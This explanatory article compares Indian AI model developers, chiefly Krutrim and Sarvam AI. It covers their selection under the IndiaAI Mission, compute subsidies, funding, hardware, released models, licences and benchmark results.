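# Krutrim, Sarvam AI and other Indian AI model developers compared

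## Who are these companies, and which of them did the government choose?

Krutrim, Sarvam AI, Gnani.ai, Soket AI and Gan.ai are Indian companies that build, or set out to build, foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. BharatGen, a publicly backed consortium under the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay, does the same kind of work. The IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI programme, supports BharatGen and four of the companies. It began in March 2024 with a five-year budget of ₹10,372 crore (about 104 billion rupees). Krutrim, which became India's first AI unicorn (a private company worth at least $1 billion) in January 2024, is not among the developers the government has named.

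Developers usually give a model's size as its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, so a 7B model has 7 billion parameters. They count training text and model output in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training a model and running the finished model to answer requests, which is called inference, both take large numbers of GPUs, the chips used for most AI work.

Indian officials and companies often use "sovereign" to describe models built and controlled within India. Developers may train a sovereign model from scratch, starting from random values, or build on a model that someone else has finished. They may keep the result private or release it with open weights, which lets anyone download the parameters, although the licence may still restrict how people use them.

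### The six developers

Bhavish Aggarwal, the founder of the ride-hailing company Ola, started Krutrim in 2023 to build AI models for India. By May 2026 the company had turned from building models to selling cloud services.

Vivek Raghavan and Pratyush Kumar founded Sarvam AI, also in 2023. Its aim is close to the government's. In Business Today's *Sarvam's Vivek Raghavan on why sovereign AI is no longer optional* (2026), published after a $300 million fundraising, Raghavan argued that India must invest in its own models, computing power and talent to depend less on foreign platforms.

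The other three companies are more specialised, at least in what they promised the government. Gnani.ai works on models that process speech in several languages in real time. Gan.ai works on text-to-speech, which turns written words into speech. Soket AI proposed a large open-source text model for India's many languages, intended for use in defence, healthcare and education.

BharatGen began in the autumn of 2024. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IIT Bombay's BharatGen Leads India's Big AI Build*, it plans multilingual open-source models ranging from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. It started with public money, whereas Sarvam and Krutrim both raised private capital, so comparing their funding directly is a little misleading.

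### The call for proposals

On 30 January 2025 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) invited startups, researchers and entrepreneurs to propose Indian foundation models. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had released its R1 model ten days earlier. *India Pushes to Build Indigenous AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that DeepSeek's low spending had inspired several Indian AI leaders.

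MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025) lists the conditions. Applicants could propose large language models (LLMs), small language models (SLMs) or multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text, but they had to train them on Indian datasets. The ministry would consider the team's experience, the data and architecture plan, the timetable, the use cases, legal and ethical compliance, the prospects for scaling up and the budget. It accepted proposals on a rolling basis and said it would evaluate them in the order they arrived.

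The earliest count was 67 proposals. Inc42's *Govt Receives 67 Proposals For Building AI Foundational Model* cites a senior official who told The Indian Express that 20 of these were for LLMs and the rest were for small, sector-specific models, including one from a group of doctors working on breast cancer. The figure of 67 is still cited, but it covers only the opening weeks. The total had reached 506 when the third phase of submissions closed on 30 April 2025, according to IndiaAI, the agency that runs the mission.

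The government chose Sarvam on 26 April 2025, before that deadline and ahead of every other applicant. According to *India Pushes to Build Indigenous AI*, Sarvam agreed to build a multilingual model with 70 billion parameters. Other accounts from the following weeks described the planned model as open source, with 120 billion parameters. The larger of the two Sarvam models that ministers later credited to the programme has 105 billion, so the 70 billion figure was probably an initial plan.

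About a month later the government added Soket AI, Gnani.ai and Gan.ai. NeGD (2025), the ministry's e-governance division, listed what each had promised:

- Soket AI: an open-source model with 120 billion parameters
- Gnani.ai: a voice model with 14 billion parameters
- Gan.ai: a multilingual model with 70 billion parameters, aimed at "superhuman" text-to-speech

Inc42's *Inside India's High-Stakes Bet To Build Its Own GPT* listed Gnani's model at 16 billion parameters instead of 14 billion and included the companies' timetables. Soket expected to have a 7-billion-parameter model in six months and the first version of its full model in twelve. Gnani expected to finish its model in six to eight months.

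The government chose eight more developers in a second round in September 2025. Inc42's *IndiaAI Mission* lists them as Tech Mahindra, Fractal Analytics, Avataar AI, ZenteiQ, Genloop Intelligence, NeuroDX (also called Intellihealth), Shodh AI and the BharatGen consortium. Tech Mahindra is a large IT services company, while NeuroDX works in health. By then, the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had shifted the emphasis toward small models. Business Standard reported him as saying that India would still need large general models, but that the government would prefer small ones for fields such as education, agriculture, law and manufacturing.

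That made twelve developers. PIB, the government's press office, published the full list and called them all startups, but BharatGen is not a startup and the term hardly fits Tech Mahindra.

The number changed again on 22 July 2026, when Vaishnaw told Parliament that the government had identified 20 proposals for support, 12 for LLMs and 8 for SLMs, as reported in ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). Two weeks later a junior minister gave Parliament the same total but described the group of 12 as multimodal models. He added that the applicants will keep the intellectual property, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). In both replies the ministers singled out models from only four developers: Sarvam, Gnani, BharatGen and Avataar. It is unclear how the 20 proposals correspond to the twelve developers. Some developers may hold more than one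 proposal, or the government may have added names since the September round.

### Krutrim's application

Krutrim probably applied. Inc42 listed it with Sarvam and CoRover.ai, another startup, among the companies that had submitted proposals for LLMs. The article is undated, but its text puts it about a month after the call, in February or early March 2025. Inc42's *Sarvam, Gnani Likely To Get Incentives For Building AI Models* repeated the claim, but both articles rest on the same report in The Indian Express, so they count as one piece of evidence. The evidence for Soket is better, because Soket told Inc42 that it had applied and was waiting for an answer.

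The outcome of Krutrim's proposal is unclear. Rejection is a reasonable guess, because Krutrim is not on PIB's list of the twelve successful applicants, but nobody has documented one. Krutrim might instead have withdrawn, or its proposal might not have been examined among the 506 submitted. It could even be one of the 20 proposals of July 2026, most of which the ministers did not name, although a company that had by then moved to cloud services would be an odd choice.

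### What the government pays for

Official and press accounts give three different figures for how much of a developer's computing bill the state covers. The figures come from different dates and do not all describe the same users.

The 40% figure is the oldest, dating from January 2025. When MeitY opened the call that month, it also announced that ten cloud providers would rent out more than 18,000 GPUs at prices set by competitive bidding, and that the mission would pay up to 40% of the cost for eligible users. These included academics, small businesses, startups and public bodies, so the subsidy was not specific to foundation models. Developers chosen under the call could also receive grants and compute credits as they reached milestones, and equity investment if both sides agreed.

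Around mid-2025, two articles reported a higher subsidy. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* quoted a person familiar with the matter as saying that the government would pay the whole computing bill for training foundation models, and that a 40% subsidy applied to other work such as inference and applications. Inc42's *Govt To Offer 100% Compute Subsidy To Sarvam, Others For Foundational Models* reported the same, citing unnamed sources of the news site Moneycontrol. The two articles may well have the same source.

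In February 2026 the government published a lower figure. PIB's *India AI Stack* (2026) put support for startups building sovereign models at "up to 25% of compute costs", through a mix of grants and equity. It did not explain how this figure related to the 40% or the reported 100%.

Under the 40% subsidy scheme, Sarvam's first allocation was 4,096 H100s, Nvidia GPUs widely used to train large models. Outlook Business put the bill at ₹246.71 crore and the subsidy at ₹98.68 crore, or 40%, leaving Sarvam to pay about ₹148 crore.

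Judging by the bill, Sarvam seems to have received roughly half a year on the cluster. In the bidding that MeitY published, the lowest price for H100s of the kind used in large clusters, reserved for six months in groups of eight, worked out at ₹139 per GPU per hour. At that price, ₹246.71 crore pays for 4,096 GPUs running continuously for about 180 days. The subsidy would have reduced Sarvam's cost to about ₹83 an hour, which fits the government's later advertisement of GPUs at under ₹100. If the ministry's comparison is right, much of the saving came from the bidding itself. The ministry put the market price of a single such GPU, on the same six-month terms, at ₹400.50 an hour.

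No other early user received nearly as much in subsidies as Sarvam. Outlook Business put the total the mission had disbursed under the scheme at about ₹111.85 crore. If that total includes Sarvam's ₹98.68 crore, Sarvam received 88% of it.

By June 2026 the government had committed far more, and to more developers. The amounts below are planned support reported by Business Today (2026), not payments already made.

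| Developer | Chosen | Planned support (₹ crore) |
|---|---|---|
| BharatGen | September 2025 | 1,058.52 |
| Sarvam AI | April 2025 | 246.72 |
| ZenteiQ | September 2025 | 206.49 |
| Gnani.ai | May 2025 | 177.27 |
| Soket AI | May 2025 | 177.08 |
| Fractal Analytics | September 2025 | 137.91 |
| Gan.ai | May 2025 | 110.03 |
| NeuroDX (Intellihealth) | September 2025 | 49.50 |
| Avataar AI | September 2025 | 16.10 |
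| Shodh AI | September 2025 | 9.40 |
| Tech Mahindra | September 2025 | 2.66 |
| Genloop | September 2025 | 2.61 |

The total is about ₹2,194 crore, roughly a fifth of the mission's five-year budget. BharatGen has 48% of that total, the largest allocation of the twelve. The article described Sarvam's allocation as the largest, which is true only among the companies, a group that excludes BharatGen. BharatGen already led in the September round, when Business Today (2025) reported that it would get ₹989 crore of a ₹1,500 crore tranche. Its allocation has since grown by about 7%.

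The table lists ₹246.72 crore of planned support for Sarvam, which is, to within rounding, the whole of the bill on which Sarvam had earlier received a 40% subsidy. We would expect this if the government did move to paying 100% for foundation models, and it is better evidence for that than the anonymous quotations. But Business Today may instead have listed the full value of the computing time that the government allotted to each developer, regardless of who pays for it. The official "up to 25%" fits neither explanation. Without the contracts, it is hard to say more than that Sarvam's subsidy began at 40% and may have risen.

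Ministers told Parliament in July and August 2026 that the mission had sanctioned 93.18 lakh (9.3 million) GPU hours for 237 projects. But by the calculation above, Sarvam's first allocation alone came to nearly 18 million hours. The parliamentary figure must either leave out the foundation-model builders or count hours differently, so it can't be used to estimate their share of the computing power.

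### A state shareholding in Sarvam

Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reported that the central government was set to acquire between 1% and 2% of the company in return for the subsidised computing. It would receive the stake through convertible instruments, which turn into shares later on agreed terms. The report tied the plan to a $300 million funding round that valued Sarvam at $1.5 billion.

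At that valuation the stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million. Sarvam's planned support of ₹246.72 crore is about $28 million at the exchange rate MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East used for BharatGen's grant. The state would therefore get a stake in about the reported range by converting most or all of that support into shares at the price private investors paid. Converting only the original 40% subsidy would give it less than 1%. Convertible instruments often carry a discount, so the actual terms could differ, but these figures suggest that the plan covered more than the original subsidy.

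Sarvam has since completed the fundraising. Whether the government has taken its shares remains unconfirmed, and the stake is best treated as a plan.

Shares would give the state a return if Sarvam prospers, but a stake of 1% or 2% would give it little say in what the company does, and Sarvam keeps the intellectual property. These limits became a public issue in November 2026, when Sarvam began offering Chinese open-weight models to its customers. Srinath Sridharan and Anand Venkatanarayanan argued in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* (2026) that a company with preferential access to GPUs must remain accountable for the capabilities that the public paid it to develop. Amar Ujala's *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026) reported that the government denied any misuse of the mission's support, saying it had given the money for Indian models and that Sarvam's commercial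 services were a separate business.

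## How do their money and computing power compare?

Investors have put about $350 million into Sarvam, most of it in 2026. That is more than ten times what the government plans to spend on Sarvam's computing. Krutrim raised $50 million from outside investors in January 2024 and has since depended on its founder and on lenders. Yet Krutrim reports more than six times Sarvam's revenue for the year ending March 2026 (FY26). It now sells computing power, and it has not disclosed how much of that revenue came from other Ola group companies.

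### Krutrim's funding

Krutrim became a unicorn on a fairly small investment. According to The Statesman's *Krutrim becomes India’s 1st AI unicorn with latest funding*, investors led by Matrix Partners India and others paid $50 million for shares at a $1 billion valuation, or only about 5% of the company. No later share sale has tested that valuation. Vardhan, in *Ola Electric promoter pledges 2.43% stake to secure debt for Krutrim*, puts the total raised at about $75 million. The other $25 million may be debt, because Outlook Business' *Ola's Krutrim in Crisis*, written around the end of 2025, found no outside funding after the first $50 million.

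Early in 2025, senior Krutrim staff began to worry that cash was running short. Aggarwal responded on social media that he was investing ₹2,000 crore (more than $200 million), reportedly from his family office, and promised to raise ₹10,000 crore (more than $1 billion) by the end of the year. The larger sum had not arrived when Outlook Business published its article, and there has been no sign of it since. It is also unclear how much of the ₹2,000 crore reached Krutrim. If Aggarwal paid all of it, Krutrim has had at least $250 million to spend, and the gap between it and Sarvam is much smaller than the gap in their outside funding.

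Krutrim also borrowed against Aggarwal's shares in Ola Electric, his listed scooter company. He pledged 10.71 crore shares, or 2.43% of Ola Electric, to help fund Krutrim's data centre. The lenders included funds run by Avendus and InCred, two Indian finance firms. Outlook Business's *Bhavish Aggarwal Pays ₹20cr Collateral* reported that Krutrim's bonds paid interest of 14.9% to 15.9% and that the pledged shares were worth more than twice the loan.

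Those details give a rough upper limit on the debt. Ola Electric's shares had fallen about 35% from their listing price of ₹76, so the pledged shares were worth around ₹530 crore and the loan was probably below ₹265 crore. Interest on ₹265 crore would be about ₹40 crore a year.

The pledge seems to have ended. In autumn 2026 Aggarwal pledged a different stake, 4.32%, to buy new Ola Electric shares, and a notice on Zerodha's *OLA Electric Mobilit* page described the rest of his holding as unencumbered. Krutrim may have repaid the lenders or refinanced the loan against something else.

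### The turn to cloud services

Krutrim announced in May 2026 that it was now an AI cloud company, which rents computing power and software tools to businesses. Rediff's *How Krutrim Became India's First AI Unicorn* (2026) repeated the announcement largely in the words of Krutrim's press release. The company said the change began with a "business realignment" in late 2025, when it moved money and staff into the cloud business and paused its chip design.

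Former employees told Outlook Business that Aggarwal had set out to compete with OpenAI in models, Nvidia in chips and Microsoft in data centres, all at once. In early 2025 he became interested in Perplexity, an AI search company, and Krutrim told teams that had been training models to build a similar product. One former executive said that such a product mostly needs engineers who can connect existing open-source models, while Krutrim had hired for data science and research. Most of these accounts are anonymous and come from people who left, and Ola declined to comment, but the accounts are consistent with the record of departures.

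About a dozen senior people had left Krutrim by the end of 2025, including the heads of engineering and of AI server software. Rajesh Jayaram, a hardware architect with more than two decades at Intel, left after about a year. *Can Bhavish Aggarwal Drag Ola Krutrim Out Of The Rut?* also lists among the departures Chandra Khatri, the founding head of AI, and Sambit Sahu, a cofounder of the group's chip venture, Bodhi Computing. A senior executive in the cloud business, which Krutrim later chose as its future, told Outlook Business that he quit because Aggarwal wanted to build in six months what had taken Amazon's cloud division about 25 years.

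Reports differ on how many jobs Krutrim cut, partly because they cover different periods. Outlook Business counted more than 100 between May and August 2025, almost a fifth of the staff. Entrepreneur India's *Krutrim Shifts to AI Cloud, Reports INR 300 Cr Revenue in FY26* (2026) gave over 150 for the year. AIChief's *India's first GenAI unicorn shifts to cloud services*, a repost of a May 2026 TechCrunch report, put the total at more than 200 over several rounds. Measured against the May 2025 headcount, 200 would be almost two-fifths of the staff.

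Krutrim withdrew its consumer app, Kruti, from the app stores in April 2026, a month before announcing its new direction. Aggarwal had decided in mid-2024 to turn the company's chatbot into Kruti, an assistant that could book cabs, order food and pay bills, but the app appeared only in June 2025. Entrepreneur India's *Krutrim’s Layoffs Cloud the Future of Its Next AI Model Launch* cited an estimate of 270,000 downloads in its first months. In December Google's app store still showed over 100,000, which is consistent with that estimate because the store rounds down to broad bands. By comparison, ChatGPT had more than 110 million users in India.

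### Testing Krutrim's first profit

Krutrim reported revenue of about ₹300 crore for FY26, three times the previous year's, and its first annual profit. It said profit after tax was more than 10% of revenue, or at least ₹30 crore. It also said it needed no immediate outside funding, including from Aggarwal. These are the company's own figures, and no audited accounts for the year have surfaced.

The main doubt about Krutrim's revenue is who its customers are. Whalesbook's *Krutrim Shifts to AI Cloud, Reports First Profit Amid Ola Funding* puts FY25 revenue at ₹101.7 crore, with 90% from Ola group companies, which leaves about ₹10 crore from other customers. AIChief also gives the 90% figure. Krutrim has not disclosed the split for FY26 and did not answer TechCrunch's questions about it.

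Without the split between Ola companies and outside customers, Krutrim's outside revenue for FY26 can only be estimated. If the group spent the same amount as in FY25, outside customers must have paid about ₹208 crore, about twenty times as much as the year before. If the group's share stayed at 90%, Ola companies paid ₹270 crore and outside customers only ₹30 crore. The actual outside revenue is probably between these two estimates.

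Krutrim responds that it has more than 25 large enterprise customers, in industries such as telecoms, finance and healthcare, and that outside customers have committed to most of its GPU capacity. However, in June 2025 the Economic Times described the industry's response to Krutrim's models and cloud products as "tepid", according to Entrepreneur India, and some customers had gone back to Amazon and other established providers. Around the end of 2025, about three quarters of the way through FY26, Outlook Business reported that the cloud business still had no significant outside customers. Krutrim could have signed 25 after that, but they would have had little time to contribute to FY26 revenue.

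The claim about GPU capacity could also be true even if the Ola group provides most of Krutrim's revenue. "Committed" capacity may refer to contracts for future use. And the Ola companies may buy services that need few GPUs, such as Krutrim's maps, which would leave most of the GPUs to outsiders.

Companies in the same group need not charge each other market prices, so a profit on sales between them is weaker evidence of demand. The Ola companies are also in poor financial shape. Ola Electric's *Integrated Filing* (2026) shows revenue of ₹2,253 crore and a loss of ₹1,833 crore for FY26. Only ₹265 crore came in the last quarter, less than half the year's quarterly average. The auditors gave an unqualified opinion in Ola Electric's *Submission of Audited Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026), but they treated the company's ability to stay in business as a key audit matter.

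The ride-hailing business is also in trouble. Outlook Business' *Ola Cabs Loss Widens To ₹662.4 Crore In FY25* reported that revenue at ANI Technologies, the parent company of the ride-hailing business, fell 42% to ₹1,170.9 crore in FY25. These companies could have paid Krutrim ₹270 crore, about 8% of their combined revenue using the latest figure for each, but it seems less likely that they could increase that amount every year. Krutrim's profit may well be real, but it could disappear quickly unless outside customers now provide much of the revenue.

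### Sarvam's funding

Sarvam raised $41 million in December 2023, in a round led by the venture capital firm Lightspeed. It announced its next large round in *Announcing Series B* (15 June 2026), where it said it had raised $234 million of a planned $300 million, at a valuation of $1.5 billion. HCLTech, one of India's largest IT services companies, provided $150 million of the $234 million. The other investors were Bessemer Venture Partners, Khosla Ventures and Peak XV Partners.

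HCLTech had commercial reasons to invest. It already sells to the banks, insurers and governments that Sarvam wants as customers, and some of them are nervous about sending sensitive data through American clouds, according to The Next Web's *Sarvam becomes India’s newest AI unicorn with a $234m round*. The United States had restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful models on 12 June, three days before the funding announcement. Tracxn, a company that tracks startup funding, said the order boosted funding for sovereign models. But the order is unlikely to explain the June round, since investors take months to negotiate a deal of that size.

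Sarvam raised another $75 million in August. *Sarvam AI Onboards Nvidia As Strategic Investor* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that Nvidia provided about $25 million of this for 1.66% of the company. Sarvam is an Nvidia customer, so some of the money will probably return to Nvidia as payment for chips, directly or through cloud providers. The founders together still hold more than 38% of Sarvam.

Sarvam's two rounds add up to $309 million. Tracxn gives a higher total of $345 million, made up of rounds of $255 million and $90 million (Das, 2026, *Sarvam Leads Indic AI Funding with $345 Million in 2026, Tracxn Reveals*). Exchange rates do not explain the gap. Sarvam reported about ₹698 crore in its filing for the August round, which is $75 million at roughly the rate used for the June round. It would be $90 million only if the rupee were about a fifth stronger.

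Sarvam also seems to have raised little other money between the two rounds. VCCircle's *Sarvam AI joins unicorn club with $234 mn cheque from HCL Tech* (2026) gives HCLTech's original stake as 10.46%, and after the August round it was 9.95%. Issuing ₹698 crore of new shares at the price HCLTech had paid would cause almost exactly that fall. Tracxn may have counted investments that Sarvam did not announce in June, but $309 million is the better-supported figure. Tracxn's $345 million for 2026 is also easy to confuse with the $349 million that Kanchwala gives for everything Sarvam has raised since 2023.

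Sarvam's revenue is small next to these sums. It had none in FY24, ₹1.5 crore in FY25 and ₹45.1 crore in FY26, according to VCCircle. Investors have valued the company at more than 300 times its annual revenue, though its profit or loss is unclear. Krutrim's valuation is about 32 times its reported revenue, but that valuation dates from January 2024 and investors might not pay it today.

Sarvam could eventually face a milder form of Krutrim's problem with related customers. HCLTech, one of Sarvam's largest shareholders, plans to offer Sarvam's models to its own clients, so a growing part of Sarvam's sales may pass through HCLTech. The problem would be milder because those clients would be outside businesses with a choice of suppliers.

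### The smaller developers

Private investors have put much less money into the other companies. According to Tracxn, all Indian-language AI companies except Sarvam raised a total of $54 million in seven rounds in 2026. That was more than double the $23 million they raised in 2025, but less than a fifth of what Sarvam raised. Gnani.ai raised $4.2 million of it in July. If Tracxn's count is complete, any money Soket AI and Gan.ai raised was only part of the remaining $50 million or so.

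Government support is far more important to these companies than to Sarvam. Gnani's planned support of ₹177 crore is more than four times the $4.2 million it raised in July, while Sarvam raised $309 million in two rounds in 2026, almost twelve times its planned support. At the price of Sarvam's first GPU allocation, Gnani's July round would pay for about a month on a cluster of that size, and Sarvam's two rounds would pay for nearly six years.

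### Chips and data centres

Sarvam's hardware is better documented, though it seems to rent at least most of it. Nvidia's *Sarvam Brings Sovereign AI to 1.4 Billion People* describes training on more than 4,096 H100s through Yotta, an Indian cloud provider. Nvidia is Sarvam's supplier and now a shareholder, so its praise for the results deserves some skepticism, but it should know how many chips were used. Kanchwala adds that Sarvam has access to an unspecified number of GPUs from Blackwell, the generation after the H100.

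Krutrim's claims are bigger and harder to check. A Whalesbook article on Krutrim's first profit mentions a partnership for India's first supercomputer built on Nvidia's GB200, which combines Blackwell GPUs with Nvidia's own processors. There is no good evidence that the machine is running. Krutrim does operate a working cloud. Its *India's AI-First Cloud Platform* includes a testimonial from a founder of the startup Dashtoon, who describes using Krutrim's A100s, an older Nvidia GPU. Cloudera, a data software company that works with Krutrim, says the Ola group runs critical systems on the two companies' shared technology.

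| Hardware | Announcement | Evidence that it is running |
|---|---|---|
| Krutrim's data centre | Aggarwal pledged shares to fund it in 2025 | The cloud service works, and a customer describes using A100s; capacity and ownership of the site unclear |
| Krutrim's Nvidia GB200 supercomputer | Among the company's claims by May 2026 | None beyond the claim |
| Krutrim's Bodhi chips | Chips were part of the plan from the launch in 2023 | None; Krutrim paused design in late 2025 |
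| Sarvam's H100s | First allocation of 4,096 in 2025 | Nvidia confirms their use for training, through Yotta |
| Sarvam's Blackwell GPUs | Reported in August 2026 | Sarvam has access; number and owner unclear |
| Sarvam's GPU clusters for inference | Token Factory, November 2026 | Sarvam says they run the service; owner unclear |

The chip programme was the most ambitious of these plans and the first to stop. It was already behind schedule because much of the team had quit, and it was paused in late 2025. Krutrim's cloud therefore depends on Nvidia's chips, as Sarvam's models do.

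Sarvam and Krutrim have also begun to sell similar services. Business Standard's *Explained* (2026) describes Token Factory, Sarvam's service for offering its own and other developers' models, as running on GPU clusters in India. Customers pay per token and manage no hardware. To keep the cost down, Sarvam stores parts of earlier prompts so that its GPUs don't have to process them again. Krutrim rents out GPUs and software tools. Sarvam entered this market while still raising money to train larger models, and Krutrim did so while cutting back its work on models and chips.

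## What models have they released, and how open and capable are they?

Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model, launched in February 2026, is the largest that any of these developers has released. In Sarvam's own tests, it roughly matched foreign models from spring 2025 in mathematics but was well behind them at software work. Krutrim has released no model larger than 12 billion parameters. Almost every score for an Indian model comes from its developer or a rival, and some published comparisons are unreliable.

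Several of the newer models are mixtures of experts, which contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. The parameters used for a given token, called active parameters, are therefore far fewer than the total. Sarvam's 105B model has about 10.3 billion active parameters, according to *Sarvam 105b*, a page on the model by the cloud provider Vultr.

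In the table, T stands for trillion and a dash marks a detail that remains unconfirmed.

| Model (developer) | Date | Parameters (active) | Training tokens | Starting point | Licence | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krutrim-1 | January 2024 | 7B | 2T | From scratch | — | Paper |
| Krutrim-2 | Early 2025 | 12B | — | Mistral-NeMo design; origin of weights unclear | — | Weights |
| Sarvam-1 | 2024 | about 2B | 4T | From scratch | — | Weights |
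| Sarvam-M | May 2025 | 23.6B | — | Mistral Small 3.1 | Apache 2.0 | Weights |
| Sarvam-30B | February 2026 | 30B (2.4B) | 16T | From scratch | Apache 2.0 | Weights, some test prompts |
| Sarvam-105B | February 2026 | 105B (10.3B) | 12T | From scratch | Apache 2.0 | Weights, some test prompts |
| Param-1 (BharatGen) | 2025 | 2.9B | — | From scratch | — | Paper |
| Param2 (BharatGen) | February 2026 | 17B (2.4B) | — | From scratch | — | Weights |
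| Inya VoiceOS (Gnani) | February 2026 | 5B | — | — | — | Research preview |
| EKA-1 (Soket) | November 2026 | 26.3B (3.6B) | about 7.5T | From scratch | — | Weights, tokenizer, paper |
| Dhīr (ZenteiQ) | November 2026 | 2B and 5B | — | — | — | — |
| Chariot-1 (Chariot) | November 2026 | 10.7B (4B), 1.7B and 0.7B | — | From scratch | — | Its alphabet for Indian scripts |

The details of Sarvam-1 and the two Param models come from the survey of earlier Indian models in *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a Tamil model. Param-1 supports only Hindi and English, while Param2 supports English and the 22 scheduled languages listed in India's constitution.

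### Licences and openness

Sarvam released Sarvam-M and both of its 2026 models under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets a company use a model commercially, change it and sell products built on it without paying Sarvam. The company must pass on the licence and copyright notices and mark any files it has changed. Apache 2.0 also grants patent rights, which end if the user sues over patents in the work. A distributor can add its own conditions. According to NVIDIA's *sarvamai / sarvam-m*, the copy of Sarvam-M that Nvidia hosts also comes under Nvidia's model licence.

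Krutrim says on its Krutrim-2 page that it has released the model publicly, and it points readers to the download but names no licence. A business would have to check the terms attached to the files before using the model commercially.

Sarvam calls its models open source, but it mainly offers their weights for download. Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* says that the company curated the training data in-house and built its own training software, but the company offers neither for download. Outsiders can run and adapt the models but can't rebuild them or check what they learned from. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI would require that outsiders be able to do both. The same is true of EKA-1, because Soket has published the finished model and its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, but not the training data.

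A model can be open without being independently developed. Sarvam-M has a permissive licence, but Sarvam built it on a model from the French company Mistral. Krutrim-2 may have a similar origin. Krutrim describes it as "built on the Mistral-NeMo architecture", which could mean that Krutrim copied the design and trained the model from scratch, or that it started from Mistral's trained weights. Krutrim-2's vocabulary of about 131,000 tokens matches Mistral-NeMo's, which fits either reading.

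### Training compute

The number of arithmetic operations used in training is roughly 6 × active parameters × training tokens. For each token, every active parameter takes part in about two operations to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the model.

For Krutrim-1, the estimate is 6 × 7 billion parameters × 2 trillion tokens, or 8.4 × 10²² operations. The company's paper on the model, *Krutrim LLM* (Kallappa, Kamble and colleagues, 2025), gives a rounded figure of 10²³. For Sarvam-105B, the estimate is 6 × 10.3 billion active parameters × 12 trillion tokens, or 7.4 × 10²³ operations, nearly nine times the estimate for Krutrim-1. Using all 105 billion parameters instead of the active ones would overstate the figure tenfold.

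Sarvam-30B's training compute comes to 2.3 × 10²³ floating-point operations, and that of Soket's EKA-1 to about 1.6 × 10²³. Soket has a fraction of Sarvam's money, but it used roughly twice as much compute on EKA-1 as Krutrim used on its first model.

EKA-1 also allows a rough estimate of how much of its government allocation Sarvam used. Soket AI's *EKA-1 Technical Report* puts the final training run at about 794,000 H100 GPU-hours. If Sarvam used each GPU-hour as efficiently, its two models together took about 4.8 million GPU-hours, a little over a quarter of the nearly 18 million in its first allocation. This estimate excludes experiments, failed runs, synthetic data generation and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), which could have used much of the rest.

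### Krutrim's benchmark results

Krutrim-1 was about as good in English as Llama 2 7B, which Meta released in 2023. In Kallappa and colleagues' own tests, it averaged 0.569 to Llama's 0.552 and scored higher on ten of the 16. They left out the newer Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, saying that those models had used much more computing and did not do well in Indian languages.

The paper's bigger claim, that Krutrim-1 beat OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in Indian languages, is poorly supported. GPT-3.5's seven scores for translation are identical to its seven scores for recognising paraphrases, although the two tests use different measures, so at least one set is almost certainly a copying error. The text also says that Krutrim-1 led GPT-3.5 by more than 0.8 at judging sentiment in Tamil and Telugu, but the table shows leads of 0.43 and 0.42.

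Krutrim later published much lower scores for Krutrim-1. In the IndicCOPA test, a model chooses the likelier of two causes or effects, so guessing should score about 0.5. Krutrim-1 scored 0.83 to 0.89 in the paper and 0.51 on the Krutrim-2 page. The paper used BERTScore, which measures how close two texts are in meaning and can give a wrong answer a high score. Krutrim-1's sentiment score fell from at least 0.94 to 0.65, perhaps because the paper's test included three worked examples and the later test included none.

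Krutrim-2 was an improvement in Indian languages. By Krutrim's figures, it scored 0.80 on IndicCOPA, against 0.58 for Mistral's 12-billion-parameter model. In English, it did slightly worse than Mistral's model on several tests, including MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge (0.63 against 0.68).

Krutrim also said that Krutrim-2 matched models five to ten times its size in English, but its own table contradicts this. On school mathematics problems, Krutrim-2 scored 0.71, while Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.93. Krutrim-2 came closer on a coding test, but those scores may not be comparable. Krutrim counted a success if any of ten attempts worked, and it took the larger models' scores from other publications, which may have allowed only one attempt.

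### Sarvam's benchmark results

Sarvam compared its 105B model with three open-weight models of roughly similar size: GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-Next-80B from China, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. The Sarvam model came first on five of 14 tests and was strongest at web search and long tasks that require tools. That is a respectable result for a company's first large model, and it is more believable because Sarvam also reported clear losses. On Arena Hard, which tests answers to difficult user requests, its model scored 71.0 against 88.5 for GPT-OSS-120B.

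Sarvam's second comparison, with larger models, gives a sense of its distance from the frontier.

| Test (Sarvam's figures) | Sarvam-105B | DeepSeek R1 (May 2025) | OpenAI o4-mini | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 88.3 | 87.5 | 92.7 | 70.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 78.7 | 81.0 | 81.4 | 75.4 |
| BrowseComp (finding facts on the web) | 49.5 | 3.2 | 28.3 | 14.7 |
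| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 45.0 | 57.6 | 68.1 | 66.6 |

The three rival models came out in April and May 2025, and Sarvam called the comparison models "previous-generation". So at launch Sarvam-105B was about nine months behind in mathematics and science, and considerably further behind in software. None of the three was its developer's most powerful model for long, so Sarvam-105B was even further behind the best models of February 2026.

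Sarvam bases its claims about its models' performance in Indian languages on a test it designed itself. It wrote 110 prompts in English, translated them into 22 languages, and had Google's Gemini 3 choose between the answers of Sarvam's models and those of rivals. The 105B model won 90% of these comparisons on average and the 30B model 89%. Questions translated from English miss much of how Indians use their languages and what they ask about, a weakness Krutrim had pointed out in other tests.

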